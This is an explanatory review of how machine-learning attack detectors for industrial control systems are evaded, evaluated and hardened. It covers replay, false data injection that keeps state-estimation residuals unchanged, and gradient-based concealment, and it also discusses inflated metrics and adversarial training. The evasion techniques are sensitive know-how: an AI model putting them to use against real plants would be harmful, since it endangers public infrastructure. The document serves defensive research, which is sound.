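# Defending machine-learning attack detectors in industrial control systems

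## What does a learned attack detector do in a plant, and what can an attacker change?

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process such as water treatment, power transmission or manufacturing. An attacker who breaks into one can cause physical harm. *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Umer and Jilani, 2022) describes how a former employee attacked the Maroochy water services in Australia and spilled sewage into a local park. In July 2026, a coordinated cyberattack hit water systems in several US states, and some utilities issued boil-water notices and switched to manual operation, according to *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026).

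Researchers have responded with detectors, machine-learning models that label plant data as normal or as a sign of attack. A detector works from the plant's readings, and an intruder may be able to falsify some of them. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), a summary of research by the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes an Iran-linked group that has moved on to rewriting control logic and faking the values operators see. Evasion means changing the data a trained detector receives so that it labels a real attack as normal. Engineers can try to harden a detector against evasion by training it on deliberately falsified data, screening or cleaning the input, averaging over added noise, proving properties of the trained model, or running several detectors side by side. Judging any of these defences requires some knowledge of what the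 detector computes and which of its inputs an attacker can reach.

### The path of one reading

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a small working water plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, used for security research. It purifies five gallons a minute in six stages. In the first stage, raw water enters a tank through a motorised valve, a pump sends it on to the second stage, and a sensor tagged LIT101 measures the tank's level. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, print three seconds of the plant's log, in which the valve is open and the level rises slowly from 523.867 to 524.103 to 524.221 millimetres as the tank fills.

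Each of those values starts at the sensor and crosses a ring-shaped network to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the device that reads sensors and commands pumps, valves or breakers. The PLC's control logic opens or closes the valve based on the level. A second network carries the value to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects data from all six PLCs and shows them to operators. The value then goes to the historian, a server that logs every channel once a second. The detector sits at the end of this chain. *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), for example, trained its detector only on historian data, although SWaT had also recorded network traffic.

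An attacker can alter the reading at any link, and the effect depends on which link they choose. A false value on its way to the PLC makes the controller act wrongly. In *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) attacked SWaT this way by intercepting packets on the plant's network and replacing sensor values before the PLCs received them. In one attack, they shut a pump off and held the LIT101 reading at 700 millimetres for twelve minutes to make the tank overflow. The readings did not settle until nearly two hours later.

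If an attacker falsifies a value between the PLC and the SCADA system, the controller is unaffected, but the operators and the detector receive false data. *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack from a 2017 competition of the same name (BATADAL), held on a simulated water network, that uses both kinds of falsification. The controller of two pumps receives a false tank level of 0.5 metres. One pump starts when the level drops below 4 metres and the other when it drops below 1 metre, so both run for all 60 hours of the attack, and the tank fills to 6.5 metres and overflows. Meanwhile, the attacker adds a varying offset to the level sent to the SCADA system to hide the surge from anyone monitoring it.

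*Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes the attacks in SWaT as usually not stealthy. When a malicious command changed the state of the plant, the change stayed visible in the data. A detector's score on the original SWaT recordings therefore mostly measures how well it catches attacks that aren't concealed, and researchers studying evasion have to add the concealment themselves.

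An attack's realism also depends on where the attacker alters the data. Jia and colleagues place their attacker between the sensors and the PLCs, so the camouflaged values also feed the control logic and can change what the plant does. They therefore had to recheck, for every altered sample, whether the plant still counted as under attack. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, place theirs between the PLCs and the SCADA system, which avoids this problem, and mention software flaws in the historian or in the detector's own machine as other routes for an attacker. They also note that authenticating the origin of every sensor signal, a remedy outside machine learning, would stop this kind of falsification on the network. However, many plants run decades-old devices that support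 neither authentication nor encryption, and adding these protections would burden normal operation.

### Three ways to turn readings into an alarm

Umer and Jilani sort intrusion detection into three approaches. A signature-based system matches events against a dictionary of known attacks. It raises few false alarms but misses attacks that nobody has catalogued. A specification-based system compares the plant with a model that experts wrote down, and goes wrong where pumps age or manuals contain errors. A behaviour-based system learns from the plant's own data. To support this approach, they describe a water plant where the vendor specified an upper limit of 1,100 litres for a tank and the engineers copied that figure into the control logic, but the recorded data showed that the limit in practice was 900 litres.

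Learned detectors take the behaviour-based approach. Most of those discussed below train only on normal data because, according to Erba and colleagues, operators can hardly collect examples of attacks without damaging the plant.

**Reconstruction.** An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. After training on normal operation it reproduces normal readings closely and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of its mistake can serve as an anomaly score. With *n* channels, a reading $x_i$ on channel *i* and the network's reproduction $\hat{x}_i$, the reconstruction error is

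$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2,$$

and the detector raises an alarm when $\varepsilon > \theta$. In the design that Erba and colleagues studied, the threshold θ is the 99.5th percentile of the error on the training data, which means that one normal moment in 200 lies above it. To cut false alarms the detector averages the error over a short stretch: 60 seconds for one water plant, three quarter-hour readings for another.

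Suppose a plant has three channels, tank level, inflow and outflow, each scaled from 0 to 1, and let the alarm threshold θ be 0.002. On a normal day the readings are (0.52, 0.60, 0.30) and the network returns (0.50, 0.61, 0.32). The squared errors are 0.0004, 0.0001 and 0.0004. Their mean is 0.0003, which is below θ, so there is no alarm. An attack then raises the level to 0.80 while the flows stay the same. This combination was not in the network's training data, and the network returns (0.65, 0.58, 0.35). The squared errors are 0.0225, 0.0004 and 0.0025, and their mean of about 0.0085 triggers the alarm. If the attacker can also change the level reading before it reaches the detector, they can report 0.55 instead of 0.80. The network might then return (0.54, 0.58, 0.33), which lowers the mean to about 0.0005, and the detector raises no alarm while the tank overfills.

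Dividing by *n* makes a miss on one channel count for less in a plant with more channels. With 51 channels, the same miss of 0.15 on the tank level would add 0.0225/51, or about 0.0004, to the average. With a usual error of 0.0003, the total would be about 0.0007, which would stay under the threshold even if the attacker concealed nothing.

**Forecasting with accumulated error.** Here a network predicts the next reading from the recent past, and the detector compares forecast with fact. Small errors in one direction can be the trace of a slow attack, so the detector adds them up. The usual method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In the version that Jia and colleagues used, *d[i]* is the forecast minus the actual value at time *i*, *c* is an allowance for ordinary error, and the detector keeps two running totals per sensor:

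$$SH[i]=\max(0,\;SH[i-1]+d[i]-c),\qquad SL[i]=\min(0,\;SL[i-1]+d[i]+c).$$

The detector raises an alarm when SH rises above an upper limit or SL falls below a lower one. For LIT101, those limits were 50 and −2. If the forecast were too high by 0.5 every second and the allowance were 0.1, SH would grow by 0.4 a second and reach 50 after 125 seconds. Summing errors over time therefore catches a drift too small to notice at any single moment, but only after a delay. The recurrent detector in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) sums errors over only ten time steps and ignores those within one standard deviation of their mean, so a drift that stays within that band adds nothing to the sum.

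Jia and colleagues chose the limits from the recorded attacks, taking the lowest peak that marked one. This makes the detector look better than it would in a plant that has never been attacked, which has no such peaks to use.

**Classification.** A classifier trains on examples labelled normal or attack and learns to tell them apart. This works where researchers can easily generate attacks, as in a simulated power grid. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, trained a small network on 30,000 sets of grid measurements, half of which they had falsified. It reached 98.9% accuracy and caught 98.6% of the falsified sets when the attacker made no attempt to fool the network.

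A single score can also hide which attacks a classifier recognises. In *Between Zeros and Ones*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) trained a Random Forest (a vote among many decision trees) on SWaT. Its macro F1, a measure that balances missed attacks against false alarms and weighs every class equally, was 85.44% for separating attacks from normal operation. When it also had to identify the kind of behaviour, such as drift, spike or oscillation, its macro F1 fell to 37.84%. An operator choosing between an emergency stop and a recalibration would want to know the kind of behaviour. The team labelled the behaviours with its own automatic rules, which two members checked by eye on 60 stretches of data, so the drop depends partly on how those rules define each behaviour.

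All three kinds end in a threshold or a decision boundary, and a boundary fitted to old data can fail even without an attack. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) computed the same score from the errors of each of five detectors and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training data. On SWaT's later recordings, four of the detectors scored between 78.3% and 80.3% of normal moments above the threshold, compared with 1.3% for GeCo, which derives explicit process models from normal operation. This score differs from each detector's own alarm rule, so an operator would not necessarily have faced that many alarms. Still, the errors during normal operation had changed considerably within one eleven-day recording.

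### The test beds

Nearly all the evidence about defences comes from a handful of datasets. Two are recordings of physical plants and two are simulations.

| Test bed | What it is | Channels | Normal data | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Six-stage water treatment plant at SUTD | 51, every second | 7 days | 36 in 4 days |
| WADI | Water distribution plant at SUTD | 123, every second | 14 days | 15 in 2 days |
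| BATADAL | Simulated water network of "C-Town" | 43, every hour | 365 days | 7 for training, 7 for testing |
| IEEE 118-bus | Simulated power grid | 186 measurements in Li and colleagues' version | 15,000 sets of measurements | 15,000 falsified sets |

Sources describe the same dataset differently. SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the owner's page for the dataset, lists 41 attacks, while Goh and colleagues count 36. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019) names five attacks without any physical impact, which would account for the difference. For WADI, Erba and colleagues use 82 channels and Jia and colleagues use 121. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* says the university removed some of the normal data in 2019 because the plant had been unstable. Two scores on "WADI" may therefore come from different data.

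The organisers of the BATADAL competition had already falsified some of the readings to hide the attacks. WaterFutures' *BATADAL (BATtle of the Attack Detection ALgorithms)*, a page that distributes the files, includes a warning about this. Erba and colleagues wanted to add their own concealment, so they simulated the attacks again without the organisers' falsified readings.

Kampourakis and colleagues found that the physical test beds also differ in the attacks they contain. WADI's attacks mostly show repeating patterns, while SWaT's typically show frozen readings. A detector that does well on one test bed has therefore been tested on only a narrow range of what can go wrong in a plant. SWaT's range is also narrow because 26 of its 36 attacks target a single point in a single stage.

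An attacker on a power grid has to get past a check based on an equation. Grid operators cannot measure everything, so they estimate the state of the grid, mainly the voltage at each bus (a junction where lines, generators and loads meet), from the measurements they have. In the simplified model that Li and colleagues use, the measurements are **z** = **Hx** + **e**, where **x** is the state, **H** is a matrix that encodes the grid's layout and physical parameters, and **e** is the error. The software finds the best estimate **x̂** and discards the data as faulty if the size of the difference, ‖**z** − **Hx̂**‖, exceeds a limit.

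False data injection is the alteration of these measurements so that the operator's estimate comes out wrong. An attacker who knows **H** can add a falsification of the form **Hc**. The estimate then shifts by **c**, but the residual doesn't change, because **z** + **Hc** − **H**(**x̂** + **c**) equals **z** − **Hx̂**. The built-in check therefore misses the attack. Learned detectors for the grid are meant to catch such attacks, and they can because falsified measurements still follow a different statistical pattern from real ones. The attacker needs access to many measurements. In Li and colleagues' training data, the attacker controls between 70 and 100 of the 186 measurements in each falsified set.

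### Who the attacker is

A claim that a defence works is incomplete unless it specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can reach.

Jia and colleagues distinguish hiding a real attack from provoking false alarms during normal operation. Hiding an attack is more dangerous, but false alarms gradually lead operators to distrust the detector. An attacker hides an attack by lowering the anomaly score and provokes false alarms by raising it, so a defence against one can be useless against the other.

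A white-box attacker knows the detector's parameters and thresholds, while a black-box attacker does not. Erba and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who knows only that the detector uses deep learning. In many other fields, a black-box attacker may send trial inputs and study the outputs, but Erba and colleagues rule this out because each trial in a plant could set off the alarm. An attacker's knowledge can also be mixed. In Jia and colleagues' work, the attacker knows everything about the neural network but learns only whether a given input passes the plant's rule checker, a fixed test of physical relations that must hold between sensors and actuators.

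Li and colleagues defend the white-box assumption by arguing that attackers of power grids tend to have considerable resources, as in Ukraine in 2015, and that critical infrastructure should withstand the worst case. That is a reasonable goal for a defence, but it makes a detector's failure in a white-box test weaker evidence of what an ordinary intruder could do.

Plants differ most from the image classifiers on which researchers developed the theory of evasion in how much an attacker can access. A plant spreads its equipment over several PLCs, sometimes kilometres apart, and an intruder may control only one. Erba and colleagues distinguish an unconstrained attacker, who reads and writes every channel, from a partially constrained one, who reads everything but can falsify only *k* of the *n* channels, and a fully constrained one, who reads and writes only those *k*. They choose either the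 *k* channels that suit the attacker best or those connected to a single PLC. The second choice is closer to a real break-in. Partial access can still be enough. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which attackers manipulated recurrent detectors while controlling only a subset of the variables, and concludes that good detection on clean data is no evidence of robustness.

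### How large is a change?

Researchers commonly measure the size of an attack in three ways, all based on the change **δ** between the true readings and the falsified ones. The L0 size counts how many values changed. The L2 size is the straight-line length of **δ**, $\sqrt{\sum\delta_i^2}$. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value.

In the three-channel example, the attacker moved one reading from 0.80 to 0.55. That change has an L0 size of 1, and its L2 and L-infinity sizes are both 0.25. Another attacker might change all three readings by 0.05, which gives an L0 size of 3, an L2 size of about 0.087 and an L-infinity size of 0.05. This second change is five times smaller by L-infinity but three times larger by L0, and it requires control of every channel. A defence that holds against all changes up to an L-infinity size of 0.05 would cover the second change but not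 the first.

Image researchers favour small L2 and L-infinity limits because an altered photograph is supposed to look unaltered to the human eye. Nobody inspects 51 columns of sensor data that way. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a reckless attacker, who wants to inject as much false data as possible and has no reason to limit the extra changes that hide it.

Many channels also can't be changed by small amounts. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) counts 24 continuous sensors in SWaT and 27 actuators with whole-number states, such as a pump that is on or off. Jia and colleagues limited their attack to changing sensors by 1% or 10%, but on a scale from 0 to 1 they had to let it change a pump by 1 and a valve by 0.5.

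Physics constrains the attacker. If the valve is open and the pump is off, the level has to rise, and a falsified level that stays flat contradicts the flow meter next to it. Erba and colleagues tested this with replay, in which the attacker covers an attack with readings recorded on an earlier, normal day. Every replayed value is normal on its own, but an attacker who could replay fewer than 95% of the channels increased the number of alarms, because the old readings no longer agreed with the untouched ones. Rule checkers test such physical relationships directly. One SWaT rule requires the inlet valve to be open twelve seconds after LIT101 drops to 500 millimetres or below. In the grid the relationship is exact, so a falsification that does not fit **H** leaves a larger residue for the built-in check to find.

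So a realistic limit for a plant would combine the number of channels under the attacker's control with the requirement that the result be physically consistent, and would leave the size of each change nearly free within the sensor's normal range. Much of the defence literature took over its limits, and its tools, from image research all the same. The standard test attacks use the gradient, the list of rates at which the model's error changes as each input value changes:

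- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by the same fixed amount in a single step, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the result back inside the permitted limit.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only the few values with the most influence on the output, which suits an L0 limit.

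Defenders use these attacks to produce falsified examples for training and to test the finished detector. For either use, the attacks must be adapted to the plant. Jia and colleagues found that SWaT's rule checkers easily caught a plain gradient attack on the neural network, and they had to extend the attack before it evaded both the checkers and the network. Li and colleagues kept PGD's step-by-step scheme but replaced its size limit. After each step, they projected the change onto the set of falsifications that satisfy the grid's equations. Without such an adjustment, the detector may get credit in a test for stopping falsified data that the plant's older checks would have rejected anyway.

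## How can one tell whether a defence works?

The natural way to test a defence is to attack a detector with and without it and compare the results. The results depend on what the tester lets the attacker do and how the tester counts alarms. Two studies of undefended detectors reached nearly opposite conclusions, mainly because the attackers had different powers.

### Two tests with opposite results

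Erba and colleagues trained an autoencoder on normal data from the WADI plant. Its recall, the share of attack moments it flags, was 0.68 on the recorded attacks. They then let an attacker falsify some of the 82 channels and measured recall again. In the columns with a number, they picked the channels that helped the attacker most.

| Attacker on WADI | All 82 channels | 80 | 70 | 30 | 4 | Channels of one PLC |
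|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Black-box | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Replays a normal day | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

A white-box attacker cut the detector's recall to 0.12 with only four well-chosen channels, and did equally well with the channels of a single PLC. The black-box attacker still hid between a third and three fifths of what the detector had caught before.

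Replay takes the least effort of the methods and is the least dependable. Replaying 30 channels raised recall to 0.89. However, Erba and colleagues' own figures include exceptions to the rule that replay fails with fewer than 95% of the channels. Replaying four channels on WADI lowered recall to 0.44, and replaying the channels of one PLC on BATADAL lowered it from 0.60 to 0.36. A defender therefore can't assume that partial replay will be detected.

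They also tested concealment on the running WADI plant, with the attacker controlling every channel. The detector flagged four of five process manipulations when they were not concealed and none when they were.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, also assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. They took 18 attacks from the SWaT recordings in which someone had falsified a sensor, and searched for altered versions that would raise no alarm. In one attack, a falsely high reading from the level sensor LIT301 causes a tank to run too low. Against a detector that monitored only LIT301, the search found readings that raised no alarm and were still high enough to do the damage. When the detector monitored a second channel, the only readings that avoided an alarm would no longer have drained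 the tank. For some other attacks, the search failed even against a single-channel detector. When Kravchik and Shabtai limited each change to 0.05, it failed every time.

The studies differ mainly in where the false reading goes. In Kravchik and Shabtai's study and in Jia and colleagues', the attacker sends the same false reading to the controller and the detector, so it has to be wrong enough to mislead the controller but normal enough that the detector doesn't flag it. In Erba and colleagues' study, the attacker disturbs the process by some other route, so the false readings only have to look normal.

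Kravchik and Shabtai consider their own attacker more realistic, because sensors spread over a large area are easier to reach than a protected control network. That is plausible for many plants. However, they also mention Stuxnet, a real example of the attacker they leave out. This malware sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges by sending malicious commands while replaying normal data to the SCADA system.

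The detectors also differ. Erba and colleagues' detector averages the error over all channels, while Kravchik and Shabtai's compares the largest channel error with the threshold, so the attacker has to keep the error low on every channel. Their result also depends on the failure of one search method, and a better one might succeed. They worked from recordings and acknowledge that they could not check how the real plant would have responded.

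### What the test attacker must be able to do

An adaptive attack is a test attack designed with knowledge of the defence. Without one, a tester learns only how the defence handles attackers who don't know about it. Suppose an engineer puts a filter in front of a detector to remove sudden jumps in the readings. Falsified readings made to fool the bare detector may contain jumps, so the filter would spoil them and the defence would look excellent. An attacker who knew about the filter would look for falsified readings that change gradually, and much of the gain might vanish. Even an adaptive attack gives only an upper limit on a defence's strength, since somebody may later find a better attack, and establishing a lower limit requires a proof.

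Adapting an attack to its target can take work. In Kravchik and Shabtai's detector, each reading enters several overlapping stretches of data, so they had to attack the whole processing chain at once. An attack on one stretch at a time could have failed for reasons that would not stop a determined attacker.

There seems to be no published count of how many detector defences have been tested against an adaptive attack. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, review earlier work and observe that many defences collapse under stronger, adaptive attacks, which suggests that the original tests were weak. In their own experiment, they tested undefended models on network traffic. A Random Forest with 99.98% accuracy on clean traffic lost 73 percentage points under the smallest changes they tried, while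 a convolutional network kept 95.5% accuracy. The forest has no gradient to attack, so they fooled it with examples made for the convolutional network. The convolutional network's 95.5% was measured against FGSM, a single-step attack, and a stronger attack might lower it. The attacks altered features computed from the traffic, and not every such change corresponds to traffic that someone could send.

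The tester also has to decide how many channels the attacker controls. On BATADAL, an attacker who controlled all 43 channels but knew nothing about the detector reduced recall to 0 by replaying a normal day. A detector that uses only those channels can hardly do better, because its input is genuine normal data. Almost any defence looks useless in such a test. Giving the attacker one PLC at a time would be more realistic and would show which PLC's compromise harms detection most.

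Erba (2023), in *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses such limits in one of three approaches to assessing a detector. Another is to look for the smallest change that evades the detector. The third, which Erba first published with Nils Ole Tippenhauer in 2022, is for model-free detectors, which learn from data without an explicit physical model of the plant. It sorts the test attacks by the kind of consistency in the data that each should violate, which makes a failure easier to interpret. If a detector should notice when related sensors disagree but misses an attack that causes this, the engineer knows what to repair.

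An evasion should count as successful only if no alarm sounds and the attack still causes physical damage, which testers need a simulator or a physical test bed to establish. Where the false readings also reach the PLC, an attacker can always avoid an alarm by reporting the true values, but this ends the attack, so counting it as a successful evasion would underrate the detector. A yes-or-no result can also be too crude, because an attacker may accept a slower attack, such as one that makes a tank overflow in four hours instead of one.

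### Scores that flatter the detector

Researchers usually summarise detection with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged moments that really belong to an attack. With *TP* for attack moments flagged, *FP* for normal moments flagged and *FN* for attack moments missed,

$$F1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Recall counted moment by moment does not show how many attacks were detected, which matters to operators. Erba and colleagues' recall of 0.12 could mean that the detector flagged a few attacks from start to finish and missed the rest, or that it flagged a few seconds of every attack. In the second case, operators would have had a warning of every attack.

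Point adjustment is meant to correct for this. If a detector flags at least one moment of an attack, the scorer counts the whole attack as detected, so *TP* rises, *FN* falls and *FP* stays the same. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends the practice, arguing that in a real plant it hardly matters how often the score crosses the threshold, as long as the detector catches the anomaly.

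Point adjustment can greatly inflate F1, although the argument for it is reasonable. Suppose a detector makes one decision per second for a day that includes a single ten-minute attack. It flags one second of the attack and 100 seconds of normal operation. Its plain F1 is 2/(2 + 100 + 599), or about 0.003. After point adjustment, the one flagged second counts as 600 detected seconds, while the false alarms still count as 100. F1 rises to 1,200/1,300, or about 0.92.

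Luck can produce such a score. A program that flags each second at random with 0.5% probability has a 95% chance of hitting the attack at least once. It also flags about 429 normal seconds, and if it hits the attack, its adjusted F1 is about 0.74. Kim, Choi and colleagues proved in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) that random scores can approach a perfect adjusted F1 when attacks are long. Among the SWaT results for which they had both scores, the correlation between adjusted and plain F1 was −0.59, so a higher adjusted score did not indicate a better detector.

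Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared random guessing with seven published detectors on the plant datasets:

| | SWaT, adjusted F1 | SWaT, plain F1 | WADI (127 channels), adjusted F1 | WADI (127 channels), plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.783 | 0.101 |
| Best of the seven detectors | 0.941 | 0.810 | 0.767 | 0.347 |
| Linear reconstruction (PCA) | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.621 | 0.501 |

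With point adjustment, random guessing beat every published detector. Without it, the best method in the table was principal component analysis (PCA), a linear technique much older than the neural networks. A paper that adds a defence to a neural detector and reports only adjusted F1 may therefore be defending a detector that is no better than chance.

Some versions of point adjustment are stricter about giving credit for a single alarm. Kim and colleagues propose applying the adjustment only when the detector has flagged more than K% of the attack. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a version that requires an alarm within the first *k* time steps, which suits a plant better because a warning after a tank has overflowed is of little use. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports point adjustment as a widely adopted metric, alongside plain F1, with a warning that it can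 overestimate performance.

The replacements can also mislead if researchers choose which run to report. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested these metrics with random scores on six public benchmarks, none of them SWaT or WADI. A single random run rarely came close to a real detector. But on a quarter of the 250 series in the main benchmark, the best of three random runs reached 90% of the best real detector's score on affiliation-F1, a metric that gives credit for alarms near an attack. Choosing the best run inflated scores much less under the K% rule and the metrics built on precision and recall, even with 41 runs to choose from. Readers of a defence paper should therefore check how many runs each score was chosen from.

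### False alarms

The false-positive rate is the share of normal moments that a detector flags. Erba and colleagues' detectors had a rate of 1% on both datasets. A detector that decides once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day, so at that rate it would raise about 864 false alarms. Limiting false alarms to one a day would require a rate of about 0.001%.

False flags often come in clusters, so operators may face fewer separate alarms than flags. In seven hours of normal operation on the live WADI plant, Erba and colleagues' detector raised two false alarms of ten minutes each. At that rate, operators would be interrupted about seven times a day, and the alarm would be on nearly 5% of the time.

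Test beds also make alarms look more reliable than they would be in a working plant. On WADI the detector's precision was 0.77, but attacks fill several percent of the test recording. If a real plant suffered one ten-minute attack a year, and the detector had the same recall of 0.68 and the same false-positive rate, it would correctly flag 408 seconds and wrongly flag about 315,000 over the year. Only about one flagged second in 770 would belong to an attack. Recall and the false-positive rate are safer to carry over to a working plant because, unlike precision and F1, they don't depend on how common attacks are in the data.

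A defence can also raise recall while causing more false alarms, for example by lowering the detector's threshold. Recall figures for a defended and an undefended detector are comparable only if both have the same false-positive rate.

### Measuring resistance directly

Recall under attack measures detection against an attacker who can make only a fixed amount of change. Hardness of evasion measures how much an attacker has to change to avoid detection, usually averaged over many attacks. Raj and colleagues estimate it with CLEVER, a score that approximates the smallest change that makes a model give the wrong answer. Network scans scored below 1.5 and password guessing above 8, so a single average for the whole detector would have hidden its weakness against network scans.

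For a plant, the number of channels an attacker must manipulate is often the more useful measure of how hard a detector is to evade. Erba and colleagues' white-box attacker reduced recall on WADI to 0.25 with two channels, 0.12 with four and 0.07 with fifteen. These results come from an attack search and may overstate the difficulty, since a better search could need fewer channels.

Certified F1 uses a proof instead of a search for successful attacks. It counts an alarm as correct only if no change to the input up to a stated size could suppress it, and a normal moment as correct only if no such change could set off an alarm. Suppose a detector faces 1,000 attack moments, flags 800 of them and also flags 50 normal moments. Its ordinary F1 is 1,600/1,850, or about 0.86. Suppose also that the proof covers 500 of the 800 correct alarms, and that 150 normal moments are either already flagged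 or not proven safe from false alarms. The certified F1 is then 1,000/1,650, or about 0.61, and no attacker within the size limit can lower the score further.

A certified defence's guarantee usually holds up to a certified radius, the size of input change within which the detector's decision provably stays the same. A radius measured in the L2 norm covers an attacker who changes many channels slightly. Overwriting one tank level with a value from the other end of its range may exceed that radius, and the certified F1 then gives no assurance against the attack.

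## Does adversarial training make these detectors harder to evade?

The evidence that adversarial training makes these detectors harder to evade is weak. The method trains a model on perturbed examples so that it resists them, and it does not change how the finished detector runs. Results for a water network were mixed, and the studies of a power system and a water treatment plant did not generate new attacks against the retrained detector.

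### The training loop

Ordinary training looks for the model weights *w* that make the average loss small, where the loss *L* measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer *y* for an input *x*. Adversarial training replaces each input with the worst version of it that an attacker could produce by a small change:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

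The inner part stands for the attacker, who picks the change δ, of size at most ε, that raises the loss most. The outer part stands for the engineer, who adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss, averaged over the training data (the symbol 𝔼). For a neural network the exact worst case is usually too expensive to compute, so engineers approximate it with a gradient attack, usually PGD. Training then runs as a loop:

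1. Take a batch of training examples with their labels.
2. For each example, run PGD to find a change within the limit ε that raises the loss.
3. Keep the original label, because a disguised attack is still an attack.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed examples, often together with clean ones.
5. Go on to the next batch and compute new perturbations against the new weights.

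The last step matters because a perturbation that was the worst case for the model's earlier weights may be harmless against the updated ones. A shortcut that takes less computation is to generate the perturbed examples once, from another model, and retrain on them. The power-system and treatment-plant studies below both used this shortcut.

In *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Debicha, Dricot and colleagues (2021) tested the defence on a standard set of computer-network records. Their undefended neural network was 99.61% accurate, and a white-box PGD attack cut that to 8.85%. Adversarial training made the network harder to fool with small changes, but a strong enough attack still reduced its accuracy considerably. Training on larger perturbations helped up to a point, but raising the share of perturbed examples from 30% to 90% made no consistent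 difference. The defended network was also slightly less accurate on clean data, because training on perturbed examples moves the boundary between normal and attack records.

### When the detector has only seen normal data

Most plant detectors train without any examples of attacks, so there is no label to keep. Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *ARAE*, devised a version of the loop for this case, using images. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which squeezes the input into a short list of numbers called the code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the code. For each normal example *x*, PGD searches within the limit for a perturbed version *x\** whose code lies as far as possible from the code of *x*. The network then trains on the loss

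$$L=\|x-\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x^{*}))\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|\mathrm{Enc}(x^{*})-\mathrm{Enc}(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is small if the network reconstructs the clean input from the perturbed one. The second is small if the perturbation barely changes the code. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

For example, the search might perturb the three-channel plant's normal readings from (0.52, 0.60, 0.30) to (0.55, 0.57, 0.33), and the network might return (0.54, 0.58, 0.33). The first loss term is the squared distance between this output and the clean readings, 0.0004 + 0.0004 + 0.0009 = 0.0017. If the code moves from (0.40, 0.10) to (0.50, 0.05), its squared distance is 0.0125. With λ = 0.091, the second term adds about 0.0011, for a total loss of about 0.0028. Training adjusts the weights to reduce both terms.

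Adversarial training can help against concealment because an ordinary autoencoder reproduces some abnormal inputs well, which keeps their reconstruction error low. Salehi and colleagues trained two autoencoders only on images of the digit 8, one with random noise and the other with adversarial training. Given a 1, the first reproduced it perfectly, so its error would not have revealed the anomaly. The second returned an 8, which leaves a large error.

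Removing blind spots does not help a detector catch false readings that look normal. In the earlier example, the attacker reported a tank level of 0.55 instead of 0.80. Because 0.55 is close to an ordinary value for that tank, any detector that accepts normal data will accept it. At most, adversarial training can force the attacker to report values closer to normal ones. That is a real obstacle if the controller receives the same false values, but a small one if the attacker falsifies only the data sent to the SCADA system.

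The test in *ARAE* measured resistance to false alarms, so it did not measure concealment either. Salehi and colleagues perturbed normal images to make them look abnormal, then compared their adversarially trained network with a rival method. They used the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly higher than a random normal example. With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, the AUC was 0.86 for the adversarially trained network and 0.56 for the rival; with changes of up to 0.1, it was 0.76 and 0.17.

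*ARTA* (Hojjati and Armanfard, 2026) applies the min-max idea to time series with many sensors. The adversary is a second neural network that picks the short stretches of time where moving every sensor's value towards that sensor's average raises the detector's anomaly score most. The detector trains to keep its score low despite these changes. On all ten datasets, none of which was SWaT, WADI or BATADAL, the full method detected anomalies better than a version without adversarial training. On one dataset, for example, a detection score that runs from 0 to 1 and covers all thresholds rose from 0.13 to 0.31. The full method also held up better with random noise added to the test data.

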